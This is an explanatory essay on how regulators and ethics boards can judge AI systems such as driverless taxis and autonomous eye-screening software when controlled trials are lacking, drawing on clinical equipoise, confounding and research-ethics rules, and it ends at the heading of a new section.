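# Judging AI deployments whose claimed safety benefits cannot ethically be tested

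## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Some AI systems can injure or kill people, but their developers want permission to use them because they expect the systems to prevent more harm than they cause. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Medical researchers would test such an expectation with a controlled trial, in which they assign some people to the new treatment and others to the alternative, usually at random, and compare the outcomes. For some AI systems, nobody has run such a trial, and supporters or opponents say one would be unethical or unworkable. A regulator, city council or hospital board then has to decide on other evidence, knowing that people may die whether or not it approves the system.

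Research ethicists, drug regulators and epidemiologists (who study disease and injury in whole populations) have all worked on versions of this problem, and most of the useful tools come from them.

### The dispute of December 2025

In December 2025 two arguments about driverless cars were in circulation. Both started from the drug trial, and they arrived at opposite conclusions.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon in Pennsylvania, read the crash data that Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, releases about its own fleet. In an opinion article for the New York Times, he pointed out that medical researchers end a trial early if they find unexpected harm or a benefit so large that "it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo". He thought driverless cars had shown such a benefit and that governments should expand their use quickly. More than 39,000 Americans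 had died in crashes the year before, so he reasoned that delay would also lead to deaths.

Bishop and Seiberth (2026), a computer scientist and a consultant to the car industry, make the opposite argument in *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes one of them in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, without saying which. The quoted author observes that tests of driverless cars on public roads have killed and injured pedestrians and other road users, yet carmakers continue testing. If a drug trial had led to so many deaths, the author argues, someone would have halted it and begun a forensic investigation. The usual statistical defence is that human drivers would have caused deaths and injuries anyway. The author finds this inadequate, because a company testing a cancer drug cannot get round the rules by arguing that patients "would die from cancer anyway", but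 grants that there is no strict legal or functional parallel between a drug trial and a road test.

Schneier set this passage beside Slotkin's, though it was not written as a reply, and found both compelling. They can both be compelling because they take different things from the drug trial. Slotkin takes the stopping rule, which depends on comparing two groups. The Green Book author takes the rules that surround a trial, under which a company answers to somebody for each death, whatever the result of the comparison. Neither had a trial of driverless cars to cite. It is harder to say whether a rule for stopping trials can apply to something that nobody has put through a trial, and the answer depends partly on why there was no trial.

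The argument has since moved into politics. In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter, signed at first by 18 other clinicians, asking American governments to clear a regulatory path for driverless cars. They also asked for standard federal reporting of safety data by every driverless-car company, because only Waymo publishes the kind of data clinicians need. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) adds that Waymo employees wrote the main study behind the letter. Schneier had remarked that the opinion article sounded as if Waymo had paid for it. Slotkin says that neither he nor Topol is paid for their advocacy or has a financial interest in a driverless-car company.

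### What a controlled trial does

Researchers run trials because simple comparisons mislead, sometimes badly. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example using the prices and sales ranks of 9,212 toy cars on Amazon. Economic theory predicts that raising a toy's price will cut its sales, but the data showed almost no relationship between the two, and if anything higher-priced toys sold slightly better. A seller would be wrong to conclude that raising prices doesn't reduce sales, because a well-known brand, or a character from a popular television show, makes a toy sell better at any price and also leads the seller to charge more. This is confounding, which occurs when the things compared differ in some way, other than the one under study, that also affects the outcome.

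The same thing can happen with real cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers in a city injure one person per million miles on slow streets and four per million miles on fast roads, and that a driverless fleet has the same injury rates. The humans split their driving evenly between the two kinds of road, while the fleet does 90% of its driving on slow streets. The humans then average 2.5 injuries per million miles and the fleet averages 1.3. The rate ratio, which is the fleet's rate divided by the humans' rate, is 0.52, so the fleet looks almost twice as safe even though it is no safer on either kind of road.

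Chernozhukov and colleagues use a notation that makes the error visible. For a given mile of driving, write Y(1) for the injuries that would occur with the system and Y(0) for the injuries that would occur with the alternative. Only one of the two ever happens. An analyst sees the miles driven by the system (D = 1) and the miles driven by humans (D = 0), and the difference between their averages, written E, has two pieces:

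E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + {E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]}

The first term on the right is the effect of the system on the miles it drove. The term in braces is the confounding, the gap that would have existed even if humans had driven every mile. In the invented city, the effect is zero and the confounding is −1.2 injuries per million miles, so all of the apparent benefit comes from confounding.

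Random assignment removes the part in braces. If a coin toss decides which trips go to driverless cars, both groups will have about the same proportion of trips on fast roads, in rain and on Friday nights, because none of these affects the coin. The same is true of differences that nobody recorded or thought of. Statistical adjustment cannot do this, because an analyst can correct for road type only with data on road type. Some imbalance remains by chance, but it shrinks as the trial grows, and a statistician can calculate its likely size. If the outcome is rare, the trial has to be enormous. American drivers, for example, cover around 80 million miles for every death.

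That last figure comes from *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, one of the independent researchers interviewed for the article, said that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on urban streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and that he would like to see "designed experiments where we can control the situation". When research ethicists consider whether anyone may run such an experiment on people, they usually ask whether there is clinical equipoise, meaning honest disagreement among experts about which option is better.

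### Comparators and surrogate outcomes

Even a perfect trial answers only the question it was designed to answer, and that question depends mostly on two choices. The first is the comparator, meaning what would happen, or what people would use, if nobody deployed the system. Slotkin used a comparator in NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), when a radio interviewer asked him about Waymo cars that had illegally passed stopped school buses. He called it serious, then said that the alternative was human drivers, who do the same thing hundreds of thousands of times a year.

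Whether an automated vehicle is safer than human drivers depends on which drivers it is compared with. When Britain's Law Commissions consulted on a safety standard, they offered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Respondents all wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but otherwise disagreed, according to the British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The average is the easiest to beat because it includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A fleet could therefore be safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober, attentive one.

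Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains two tests with different comparators. Section 2, which is not yet in force, requires safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and also at making the country's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second test compares two futures for the whole country, so its result depends on what is assumed about the alternative. A reader commenting on Schneier's post pointed out that driverless taxis are new cars, and that the fair comparison is with people driving new cars, which have automatic emergency braking. Zipper asks what else a government could do about road deaths, and lists speed limiters, protected bike lanes and traffic cameras, all of them cheaper and already known to work.

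The other choice is what to count. A surrogate outcome is something easier to measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. In the toy-car data, a toy's sales rank is a surrogate for its sales, which outsiders cannot see. The British government proposes to use surrogates when it authorises vehicles. It would judge how they drive (control, response to hazards, obedience to traffic rules and so on) rather than set a target number of collisions, partly because early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant crash figures. That is a sensible response to a shortage of data, but it depends on good driving leading to fewer injuries across the fleet. The government states this link as its own view and gives no measurement of it.

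Slotkin's argument contains a milder case. He told NHPR that driverless cars could eliminate crashes as a leading cause of death, but the data that persuaded him concern serious crashes, most of which kill nobody. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, acknowledged to Zipper that the company's cars had not yet driven far enough to support statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Serious crashes are probably a good guide to deaths, but how good a guide needs checking. One reason for doubt, offered by Liu, is that passengers in driverless taxis may be less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a given crash deadlier.

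### The five parts of a benefit claim

"This system saves lives" is too vague for any evidence to refute. A benefit claim is a more specific statement that using a particular version of a system leads to less of a specified harm (the outcome) than a named alternative (the comparator), for named people, over a named period.

The version matters because the software keeps changing. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety record after a major update. Slotkin took comfort in how quickly a software fix for the school-bus problem could reach the cars, while Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might have caused the problem. But if companies followed Koopman's advice strictly, a fast-changing system would have hardly any record, and he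 estimates that a clear comparison with human drivers needs about two billion miles. A regulator therefore has to decide which updates make a new system. The system also includes the remote staff Waymo employs to help its cars out of difficulty, and Cummings argues that a safety figure means little without information about how much they do.

Harm to users and harm to bystanders need to be counted separately. A bystander is someone exposed to the risk who did not choose to use the system, such as a cyclist in the next lane. A single total can hide a transfer of risk from passengers to cyclists, or a benefit that has nothing to do with driving. Koopman gives the example of an empty taxi. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. If a driverless taxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, it holds half a person on average. An ordinary taxi that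 carries a passenger half the time holds one and a half, because the driver is always aboard. We would therefore expect a third as much harm to occupants in the driverless taxi, even if the two drove equally well. The empty seats do not make pedestrians any safer. The British draft principles address this by asking that vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

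The period a claim covers matters because effects change as a fleet grows. Slotkin suggested to NHPR that early adoption might bring disproportionate benefits, perhaps 40% fewer deaths from 30% adoption, though he acknowledged making up the numbers. A claim about a few hundred cars over the next two years needs different evidence from a claim about 2040, and only the first can be tested soon.

With all five parts in place, and an invented city and release number, the slogan might become:

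> During 2027 and 2028, driverless taxis running release 7 of the operator's software, with its current remote staff, will lead to fewer deaths and serious injuries per 100,000 residents than if the city refused the permit and people kept travelling as they do now. This will hold for taxi riders and, counted separately, for pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

The claim is clumsily worded, but a city could find out that it was wrong, for instance if injuries fell among passengers and rose among cyclists. If the operator moves to release 8 in March 2027, the city also knows it has a new claim to consider.

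### Harm per mile and harm per head

The rewritten claim counts harm per resident, whereas most published comparisons count harm per mile. The choice can reverse the answer, because harm per resident is harm per mile multiplied by miles per resident. If a new kind of car is safer per mile but people travel much further in it, harm per resident can rise. In Zipper's example, cars that are 20% safer, in a country that drives 30% more because of them, produce 4% more crashes (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). He expects more driving because the rides are pleasant, the taxis cover many miles empty, and commuters who can sleep or work on the way may accept a longer journey.

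Zipper's calculation assumes that driverless cars do all the driving. In a more general version, k is the rate ratio. Each mile the system takes over from a human driver saves 1 − k of an average mile's harm, and each extra mile that nobody would otherwise have driven adds k. Total harm falls only if there are fewer than (1 − k)/k extra miles for every mile taken over. If k is 0.8, the limit is a quarter of a mile, which Zipper's 30% exceeds. The study behind the clinicians' letter reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers had on the same streets, which makes k 0.15 and the limit more than five and a half miles. Growth on that scale is hard to imagine. The objection is therefore strong when the safety advantage is modest but weakens as the advantage grows, so judging it depends heavily on whether the per-mile figure is right.

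Traffic deaths per mile driven have sometimes fallen while deaths per person rose. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), US deaths per 100 million miles fell from 36.00 in 1900 to 27.26 in 1906, before jumping to 40.35 in 1907. Between 1900 and 1906, annual deaths rose from 36 to 338 as annual driving grew from 100 million miles to 1.24 billion. The population grew far less, so deaths per person rose. The same thing happened on a much smaller scale in 1994, for which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Fatalities and Fatality Rates, 1994–2024* gives 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles and 15.64 per 100,000 residents, compared with 1.75 and 15.58 the year before. Both measures have improved in the long run, but by different amounts. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* shows a 93% fall in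 deaths per mile since 1923 and a 56% fall in deaths per person since their peak in 1937.

Someone choosing a taxi for a trip they will make anyway should look at harm per mile. A city deciding whether to admit a fleet also needs to know harm per person. A trial that randomised individual trips would not measure this, because it would cover only trips people were already making and miss any extra trips the fleet encouraged. Chernozhukov and colleagues list effects of this sort, which spread beyond the people in the experiment, among the limits of randomised trials. The British government expects that vehicles as safe as careful and competent drivers will make the country's roads safer overall, but that follows only if the vehicles do not add too many miles.

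To judge a system like this, the decision-maker first has its sponsor write out the claim in full. The decision-maker then finds out whether a controlled trial is really impossible or unethical, and why. The reason may count against deployment itself, and it may also suggest a trial design that avoids the objection. If no design will work, the decision-maker has to weigh substitutes, which range from comparisons without random assignment to tests done before anyone faces the risk. The last step is to decide how strong the evidence must be and which conditions to attach to a permit.

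## Judging whether a controlled trial would be unethical

People may call a trial unethical because they think the system is too dangerous to try on anyone, or because they think it is already so much better than the alternative that researchers should not assign anyone to the alternative. Slotkin borrowed the second argument from drug trials. Research ethicists judge both objections by whether there is clinical equipoise, which means that informed experts honestly disagree about which option is better. If there is, neither objection holds, and the trial may go ahead once it passes some further checks.

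### Theoretical and clinical equipoise

Doctors owe each patient the best treatment they know of. A trial assigns treatments by chance, so a doctor who thinks one of them is better appears to wrong every patient who gets the other. The usual answer was that investigators must have no preference at all. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman (1987) argued that hardly any trial could start or finish if ethics required this condition, which he called theoretical equipoise. It holds when all the evidence for the two treatments, gut feeling included, balances exactly.

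The difficulty begins before the first patient joins. Nobody organises a trial without some reason to think the new treatment works, and that reason already tips the balance. Each result can then tip it further. Suppose, as an invented example, that an investigator has no idea how often either treatment works and regards every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The probability that the new treatment is better is then one half. One patient recovers on the new treatment, and another fails to recover on the old one. By Bayes' rule, the probability density for the new treatment's success rate x becomes 2x, and the probability that the old treatment's rate lies below x becomes 2x − x². Therefore:

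P(new treatment is better) = ∫₀¹ 2x(2x − x²) dx = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

After two patients the investigator should be about 83% confident in the new treatment, and theoretical equipoise has gone.

Doctors tend to become uneasy late in a trial, when the result falls just short of statistical significance. Freedman pointed out that the last pair of patients adds no more evidence than the first pair, so anyone who worries about the last pair should have worried from the start. He also cited a breast cancer trial that closed because too few patients joined, which its investigators blamed largely on their own lack of equipoise.

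Other writers had offered remedies, but none satisfied him. One was to randomise from the first patient, before any results could create a preference, but doctors often have to work out the dose in earlier patients. Another was to let only an independent committee see the results as they came in, which he compared to a doctor avoiding calling the laboratory for a patient's results. A third writer wondered whether medical research needed an ethics that would justify conscripting patients.

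Freedman proposed to look for uncertainty in the profession instead of in the individual doctor. Clinical equipoise exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better. An investigator may strongly prefer one treatment, provided that colleagues they consider competent prefer the other. Which of these doctors a patient sees is largely luck, so a patient assigned at random gets a treatment that a good doctor might have given them anyway. For a trial to be ethical, Freedman required that clinical equipoise exist at the start and that the design make it reasonable to expect the completed trial to end it.

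### What ends clinical equipoise

Even a strong hunch does not end clinical equipoise. For Freedman, a preference has ethical weight only if it rests on publicly presented evidence that convinces the clinical community. A promising trend halfway through a trial does not end equipoise either if it is too weak to change experts' minds. Binik, Weijer and colleagues (2011), in *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, add that such trends often appear early and then vanish.

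Equipoise ends when the evidence is so strong that "no open-minded clinician informed of the results" would still favour the losing treatment. This can happen well before the trial's planned end, for instance because the benefit or the side effects are much larger than expected. Some treatments never reach equipoise. Freedman's example is Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy whose supporters lobbied for a trial. He thought a trial would be unethical because no experts supported the remedy.

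By this test, Slotkin's argument depends on what other experts think after seeing the same data. Liu and Koopman, whom Zipper interviewed, were unconvinced. They had doubts about the kinds of road Waymo's cars had driven on and about whether the cars had driven far enough. A supporter could reply that these doubts mostly concern fast roads and deaths, and that the evidence on serious injuries in slow city traffic is much stronger, and may well be right. Experts can agree about one benefit claim and disagree about another for the same car, so it makes little sense to ask whether "driverless cars" as a whole are in equipoise.

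Slotkin's appeal to stopping rules has another weakness, which is that nobody had set one for the taxi data. Under *Chapter 11* (2022) of TCPS 2, Canada's national policy on research with people, a stopping rule is a set of criteria that researchers fix in advance, and an independent board may judge whether the results meet them. Fixing the criteria early prevents anyone from stopping just when the results happen to look good. Experts may still find the taxi data convincing, but they have to judge the data without that protection.

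Freedman's second condition is easy to overlook, and it rules out many trials that people might propose for AI systems. A trial too small to change any expert's mind exposes people to risk for nothing. If Koopman is right that a clear comparison takes about two billion miles, a randomised trial of a few thousand taxi rides with deaths as its outcome would be unethical even if the cars were perfectly safe. Freedman also applied the condition to trials in settings so artificial that doctors could not use the results. A driverless-taxi trial on closed roads in dry weather might fail it for that reason.

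### What a research ethics board does

The main rules in force overlap a good deal. TCPS 2 defines clinical equipoise as genuine uncertainty in "the relevant expert community" about which interventions are most effective, and researchers must show the board that their control group is consistent with it. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, revised in 2024, requires researchers to test a new intervention against the best proven one, with narrow exceptions. The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which many federal agencies have adopted. Its criteria, as they appear in the Social Security Administration's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, require risks to be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the research may produce, but they do not mention equipoise. Binik and colleagues note that a national advisory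 commission recommended making equipoise central to judging whether risks are reasonable.

A board first works out which risks the trial would add. Under TCPS 2's *Chapter 2* (2022), it evaluates the risks attributable to the research separately from those participants face anyway. A person with cancer who joins a drug trial is already in danger from the disease and perhaps from chemotherapy, and the board does not count those dangers against the trial. The Common Rule contains a similar instruction. This distinction also answers the Green Book's complaint about the "anyway" defence, because the existing danger does not excuse any harm the research adds.

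The board then sorts the trial's procedures into two groups, using a method called component analysis that the ethicists Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed. Some procedures are included because they might benefit the participant, such as the drug, the operation or the ride in a safer car. Others serve only to produce knowledge, such as an extra blood test or a questionnaire. Sorting them keeps the hoped-for benefit of one procedure, such as a promising drug, from being used to justify another, such as a needless biopsy.

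Equipoise applies to the procedures that might benefit participants. According to Binik and colleagues, a board checks for it by reading the protocol and the published research and, if necessary, consulting independent experts. The board does not need to hold a poll. It asks whether the evidence for each option is good enough that experts who knew all of it would still disagree. It must also be satisfied that there is enough reason to expose people to the new option and that the control group will not get substandard care.

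For procedures done only to gain knowledge, the board asks whether researchers have made the risk as small as a sound design allows, and whether the knowledge justifies the remaining risk. The Common Rule criteria in UC Davis' guidance for its researchers, *Risks and Benefits of Research*, include reducing risk by using, where appropriate, procedures that participants are already undergoing for their care. For example, a hospital trial can often take its measurements from a scan the patient needed anyway.

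Relias Media's *Here’s a short version of the criteria for approval* summarizes the Common Rule, whose criteria include equitable selection, with particular attention to vulnerable groups, and informed consent from each participant or a legal representative. Researchers also have to guard against the therapeutic misconception, a participant's mistaken belief that the trial exists to treat them. TCPS 2 therefore recommends that a patient's own doctor stay out of recruitment as far as possible. Freedman would have investigators tell patients that experts disagree, and perhaps also disclose any firm preference of their own that is based on more than a hunch.

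The board reviews riskier research more closely. In Canada, research can get a lighter review if it is "minimal risk", meaning that the harms are no more likely or severe than those participants face in the related parts of everyday life. This standard is hard to apply to a trial of driverless taxis. Riding in one is an everyday risk if the cars are as safe as ordinary traffic, but the purpose of the trial would be to find out whether they are. A careful board would therefore give such a trial a full review.

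### Objections to equipoise

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject equipoise altogether. Schwab (2004) summarizes their argument in *Determining Research through Underdetermined Treatment*. A doctor aims to help the patient, whereas a researcher aims to establish a conclusion. On their view, a researcher does not owe participants the doctor's full duty of care, so there is no conflict for equipoise to resolve. They see informed consent and a ban on exploitation as the main protections for participants.

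Paul Miller and Weijer replied that many moral rules, such as those against murder and fraud, apply across very different activities. They also argued that a doctor who runs a trial would have to set aside professional obligations to people who still depend on the doctor's judgement. This is persuasive when the investigator is a sick patient's own doctor. It is much less persuasive for a taxi passenger, who was never in a doctor's care, and an engineer running a road trial has no such obligations to set aside.

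They later combined Freedman's version of equipoise with the older, individual one, so that both the profession and the treating doctor must be uncertain. Schwab doubts that this works, because requiring each doctor to be undecided brings back the fragility that Freedman tried to remove. Binik and colleagues describe a milder arrangement, in which the board judges clinical equipoise for the trial as a whole. As an extra protection, a doctor must not enrol a patient, or keep one in the trial, if the doctor judges that this would be medically irresponsible and the evidence for that judgement would probably convince colleagues.

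Schwab also objects that patients have no say, although their bodies are at risk. The bioethicist Robert Veatch would base the decision on what informed participants would accept. Freedman had already answered an earlier argument like this. He held that offering an inferior treatment violates competent medical practice even if the patient would consent, though he left open what a doctor should do when a patient insists on one. He also doubted that enough people, particularly very ill people, would give up the best treatment for the sake of science.

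Veatch's question is easier to answer for taxis than for cancer drugs. People accept small differences in risk every day for convenience, and someone taking a taxi has far less at stake than someone choosing chemotherapy. Many passengers might be happy to have their taxi chosen at random. But the trial would also affect nearby cyclists, who would not have been asked, so the passengers' willingness cannot settle whether it is acceptable.

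A more technical objection is that the definition is ambiguous. Freedman mostly wrote about experts who do disagree, or soon will. Binik and colleagues describe boards as asking whether experts *would* disagree if they knew all the evidence. The two readings can give different answers if someone is withholding evidence, but not if everyone has seen it. The definition also does not specify how many experts must dissent. One dissenter should not be enough to keep a trial going, but a bare majority does not seem enough to end it, and boards have no agreed figure.

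The investigator who is 83% confident after two patients has good reason to choose the new treatment for a sister or a son today, but nobody would rewrite a medical guideline on two patients, and no wording removes that gap. Trials exist to gather the evidence in between, and for most of that time some participants get the option that currently looks worse. Freedman accepted this openly. He thought a trial could be ethical even if the investigators would want their own preferred treatment for their families, because medicine advances by convincing a profession. A reader who finds that answer too comfortable will want stronger consent and earlier stopping rules, and a board can reasonably ask for both.

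The philosopher Alex John London defends equipoise without relying on doctors' duties. In his account, everyone in a community has an equal claim to protection of their basic interests, and no study may knowingly sacrifice some people's interests to gain knowledge for others. Random assignment respects that claim when informed experts disagree, because some competent expert would have chosen each option for that person. This seems to be a better basis for judging AI systems used outside medicine, where there is no doctor's duty to breach.

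### Trials that randomise whole groups

The lack of a doctor matters most when researchers assign whole clinics, schools or districts to one option or the other. Some AI systems could hardly be tested any other way. Binik and colleagues argue that equipoise applies to these trials even though the researchers may never meet the people affected. They derive it from the state's relationship with the citizens who take part, who volunteer for research that benefits everyone and trust the state to protect them in return. Ethics boards provide this protection on the state's behalf, partly by requiring equipoise.

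If that is right, people in a control district who get only the usual service have no grounds for complaint as long as experts would disagree about which service is better. Binik and colleagues doubt the common suggestion that the control group should get some small benefit, such as a leaflet, because nobody has explained why a leaflet would be the right amount. They are equally sceptical of the claim that giving everyone the new service eventually makes a trial fair, because they see no argument that would justify delaying the service if withholding it is wrong.

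TCPS 2 also says that people in a control group who receive the existing treatment are no better or worse off than they would be without the research. In a trial of driverless taxis, a person assigned to a human driver loses nothing if the city has no driverless service, but if anyone there can already hail a driverless taxi, the trial takes away an option, and the researchers need consent or a good justification.

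The trust argument works less well for bystanders because it begins with citizens who volunteer, and a pedestrian in a district that gets driverless taxis has not volunteered. Canadian boards count possible harm to third parties as part of the risk, and for group trials they must consider whether people can avoid the intervention. The state presumably owes people who did not volunteer at least as much protection as those who did. A board that accepted this would apply equipoise separately to the risk to pedestrians, and would refuse a trial that experts expected to be safer for passengers but more dangerous for pedestrians.

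### When the developer holds the evidence

In medicine the expert community is fairly easy to identify, because it consists of the clinicians who treat the condition and read its journals. For an AI system, the people who know most may work for the company that sells it. Leaving them out would waste their knowledge, but including them in a tally of expert opinion would bias it towards the product. It is better to leave them out of the tally but consider their arguments, if they publish their evidence so that engineers, epidemiologists and doctors with no stake in the company can check it.

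If Freedman is right about hunches and unpublished evidence, a developer's confidence in its system is not enough to justify refusing a trial. A company may be 99% sure that its system saves lives, and may even be correct, but a trial remains ethical while independent experts have no good reason to share that certainty.

The ambiguity in the definition matters in practice when evidence is unpublished. If equipoise depended on what experts *currently* think, a developer could keep them uncertain by withholding data, including evidence that its system was dangerous, and the trial would look acceptable. On the other reading, the board has to ask what experts would think if they saw the withheld data. Boards should use this second reading for AI systems, and they have some means of enforcing it. TCPS 2 requires researchers to present a proposed trial in the context of a systematic review of earlier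 work. If a board lacks safety information about a medical device, it should advise the researcher to get it from the manufacturer. The board can decline to approve the trial until the information arrives.

Even published results may not settle whether a controlled trial would be unethical. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed AI models that pick which embryo to transfer to the womb. One model scored 0.93 for predicting pregnancy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But most of the embryos in the test were so poor that a clinic would have thrown them away, and these are easy to tell from healthy ones. Another model was 96.94% accurate at separating good embryos from poor ones, in a test that left out the middling ones. Neither figure measures how well the models choose between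 several embryos that all look reasonable, which is the choice a clinic usually faces.

Afnan and colleagues concluded that it was very difficult to tell from the literature whether equipoise existed, because nobody had specified when clinics would use the models, whether staff would always follow them, or which patients the results applied to. They also knew of no studies that checked a model on embryos from a different clinic. This lack of evidence should not be treated as equipoise, in which experts have weighed the evidence and still disagree. When experts have no evidence to weigh, a board should first ask for a validation study on stored images, which puts no patient at risk, and consider a trial afterwards.

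Equipoise can change with the evidence, so a software update reopens the question of whether a trial would be ethical. Fernandes, Patino and Ferreira (2026), in *Evidence-based uncertainty*, write that researchers should reassess equipoise as new information emerges. When an AI system is updated, a board can ask whether an expert who was convinced by the old results would have a good reason to think they no longer apply. A retrained model gives such a reason, and a small change to how a car detects pedestrians might, but a redesigned screen layout probably doesn't. An update may restore uncertainty that an earlier trial had removed, or it may reduce uncertainty by fixing the one fault that made experts hesitate. In Canada, researchers must submit an update that arrives during a trial to the board, whose review continues for the life of the project.

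### Two studies of trials of autonomous AI

Some of these questions have come up in trials of software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and is a leading cause of blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that reads photographs of the eye and gives a result without a specialist involved. It was the first autonomous medical AI the agency had authorised.

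*Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* (Youssef, Nichol and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 11 investigators who had worked on trials of AI systems. Six came from ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, and the rest from a non-profit organisation and the private sector. The interviews covered seven principles of research ethics endorsed by the US National Institutes of Health, including scientific validity, fair selection and informed consent. The investigators thought all seven applied to AI but were less sure how to apply them, and they disagreed about trials. One said that only a randomised trial could show whether adding AI to a clinic improves patients' outcomes. Another thought that an overloaded clinic might be unable to run one, because staff would have to follow two different routines at once. A third called it unethical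 to assume that a trial must cost $40 million, because poorer countries could never afford the evidence.

Youssef and colleagues inferred from these interviews that equipoise is more complex for AI than for a drug, because an AI system affects how a whole clinic works as well as how one patient fares. Usual care also varies so much between clinics that a system could be better than usual care in one clinic and worse in another. One investigator asked what happens when a clinic already uses an AI system, since the trial would then compare one AI with another.

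The same seven researchers then put the question to a wider group in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026). This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer surveys anonymously, see a summary of the answers and then try to agree. The researchers invited 24 experts, and 14 took part, from fields including ophthalmology, bioethics, health policy and patient advocacy. Twelve answered the first survey, 10 answered the second and 13 joined the final meeting. The first survey suggested that equipoise can be hard to establish for AI tools, but most of the panel disagreed and thought the issue was much the same as for other medical interventions.

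The panelists disagreed, however, on what the uncertainty should concern. Several wanted it to be about what happens after screening, such as whether patients get follow-up and treatment. Two thought uncertainty about screening alone was enough. One panelist cited melanoma, where more diagnosis has not improved long-term outcomes. Another objected that this reasoning could become an excuse for not screening people without insurance.

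In the second survey, nine statements reached strong agreement, meaning at least eight out of ten raters agreed. One was that researchers must compare the tool with the care an ophthalmologist would give. Two more statements reached moderate agreement, and four split the panel almost evenly. Three of those four were about whether evaluating AI differs from evaluating any other treatment. The panel ended with nine recommendations, including that trials should measure whether patients can get care after a positive result.

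Both studies are small, and every expert on the panel worked in the United States. Risa Wolf, who led ACCESS, and Michael Abràmoff, who led the main study of an autonomous system in primary care, co-wrote both. Neither study can show how common a view is, so they are more useful as a list of questions that a board is likely to face. The dispute about screening and treatment matters a great deal in an actual decision.

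### A worked decision: screening young people for diabetic eye disease

A hypothetical board is reviewing a trial like ACCESS. The details of the trial come from the description Nichol and colleagues gave their panel, but the board's reasoning is invented. The regulator has authorised the AI system for adults. The investigators have already used it in children and reported that it was safe and effective. They also found that young people from minority groups, from poorer families or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were less likely to have the recommended eye examination and more likely to have the disease. They now want to randomise patients at two clinics either to have the AI examination during a diabetes appointment or to see an eye-care professional in the usual way. The trial will measure how many in each group get screened and whether those who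 test positive on the AI go for follow-up.

The board first considers the claim that offering the AI examination at these two clinics leads to less untreated eye disease among young people with diabetes over the next year than usual referral does. The trial would measure screening and follow-up as surrogates for untreated disease and, less directly, for blindness. The board accepts these surrogates because waiting for children to lose their sight would take decades and nobody would allow it, but it asks the investigators to state clearly in their report that they did not measure vision.

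It then sorts the procedures.

| Procedure | Purpose | What the board asks |
|---|---|---|
| AI examination in the diabetes clinic | May benefit the patient | Would informed experts disagree about whether it is better than referral? |
| Referral to an eye-care professional | May benefit the patient | Is it the care these patients would otherwise get? |
| Questionnaire for families | Knowledge only | Is it as short as it can be? |
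| Keeping images to improve the software | Benefits the developer | Can families refuse this and still take part? |

The hard part is deciding whether there is equipoise. There is hardly any about screening rates alone, since few experts would expect a referral to another building to lead to more examinations than a camera in the room. One member argues that the trial is therefore unethical and that every patient should get the camera. Another replies that the screening rate is only part of what matters to patients. An eye-care professional can check for several conditions, while the software checks for one, and a family with a negative result from the camera might skip the fuller examination. False alarms would also send some children to unnecessary appointments. And if families cannot get treatment after a positive result, more screening may achieve little.

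The board consults two ophthalmologists with no connection to the developer, who read the same evidence and disagree. One would use the camera for every patient now, and the other would wait to see whether patients get follow-up care. The board decides that clinical equipoise exists for the whole claim, though by a narrower margin than the investigators suggested. It would have decided differently if the clinics already offered the camera to everyone, because the control group would then lose something experts had good reason to value.

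Another problem is that some children may test positive and never see a specialist. One member of the Delphi panel asked whether the researchers may only observe this or must book the appointment themselves. Booking every appointment immediately would prevent the trial from showing what the AI examination does by itself, but never booking one could let a child go blind. The board requires the researchers to record whether each family has attended within a set period, short enough to be medically safe, and then to contact every family that has not. The waiting period lets them measure the effect of the AI examination alone without leaving any child without help for long.

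The board wants parents' permission and the agreement of children old enough to give it. The investigators must explain on the consent form that software will read the images without a specialist, that experts disagree about whether this is better overall, and what the developer may do with the images afterwards. Someone other than the child's diabetes doctor should ask for consent. To make selection fairer, the board asks the investigators to invite patients who have missed appointments as well as those who attend, because a camera in a clinic doesn't help patients who rarely come, and these are often the ones at greatest risk. The investigators must also decide in advance how large a difference in accuracy between groups would make them change the system or stop using it.

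With those changes, the board approves the trial for the software version named in the protocol, and the developer must report any update before using it on participants. In the real trial, the AI examination raised screening rates, including among groups that had lacked access. A board reviewing the same proposal for a similar clinic today would have a harder time finding experts who still preferred referral alone. It could still approve a trial of a question experts disagree about, such as whether the extra screening prevents vision loss.

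## What the reason for not testing implies about deployment

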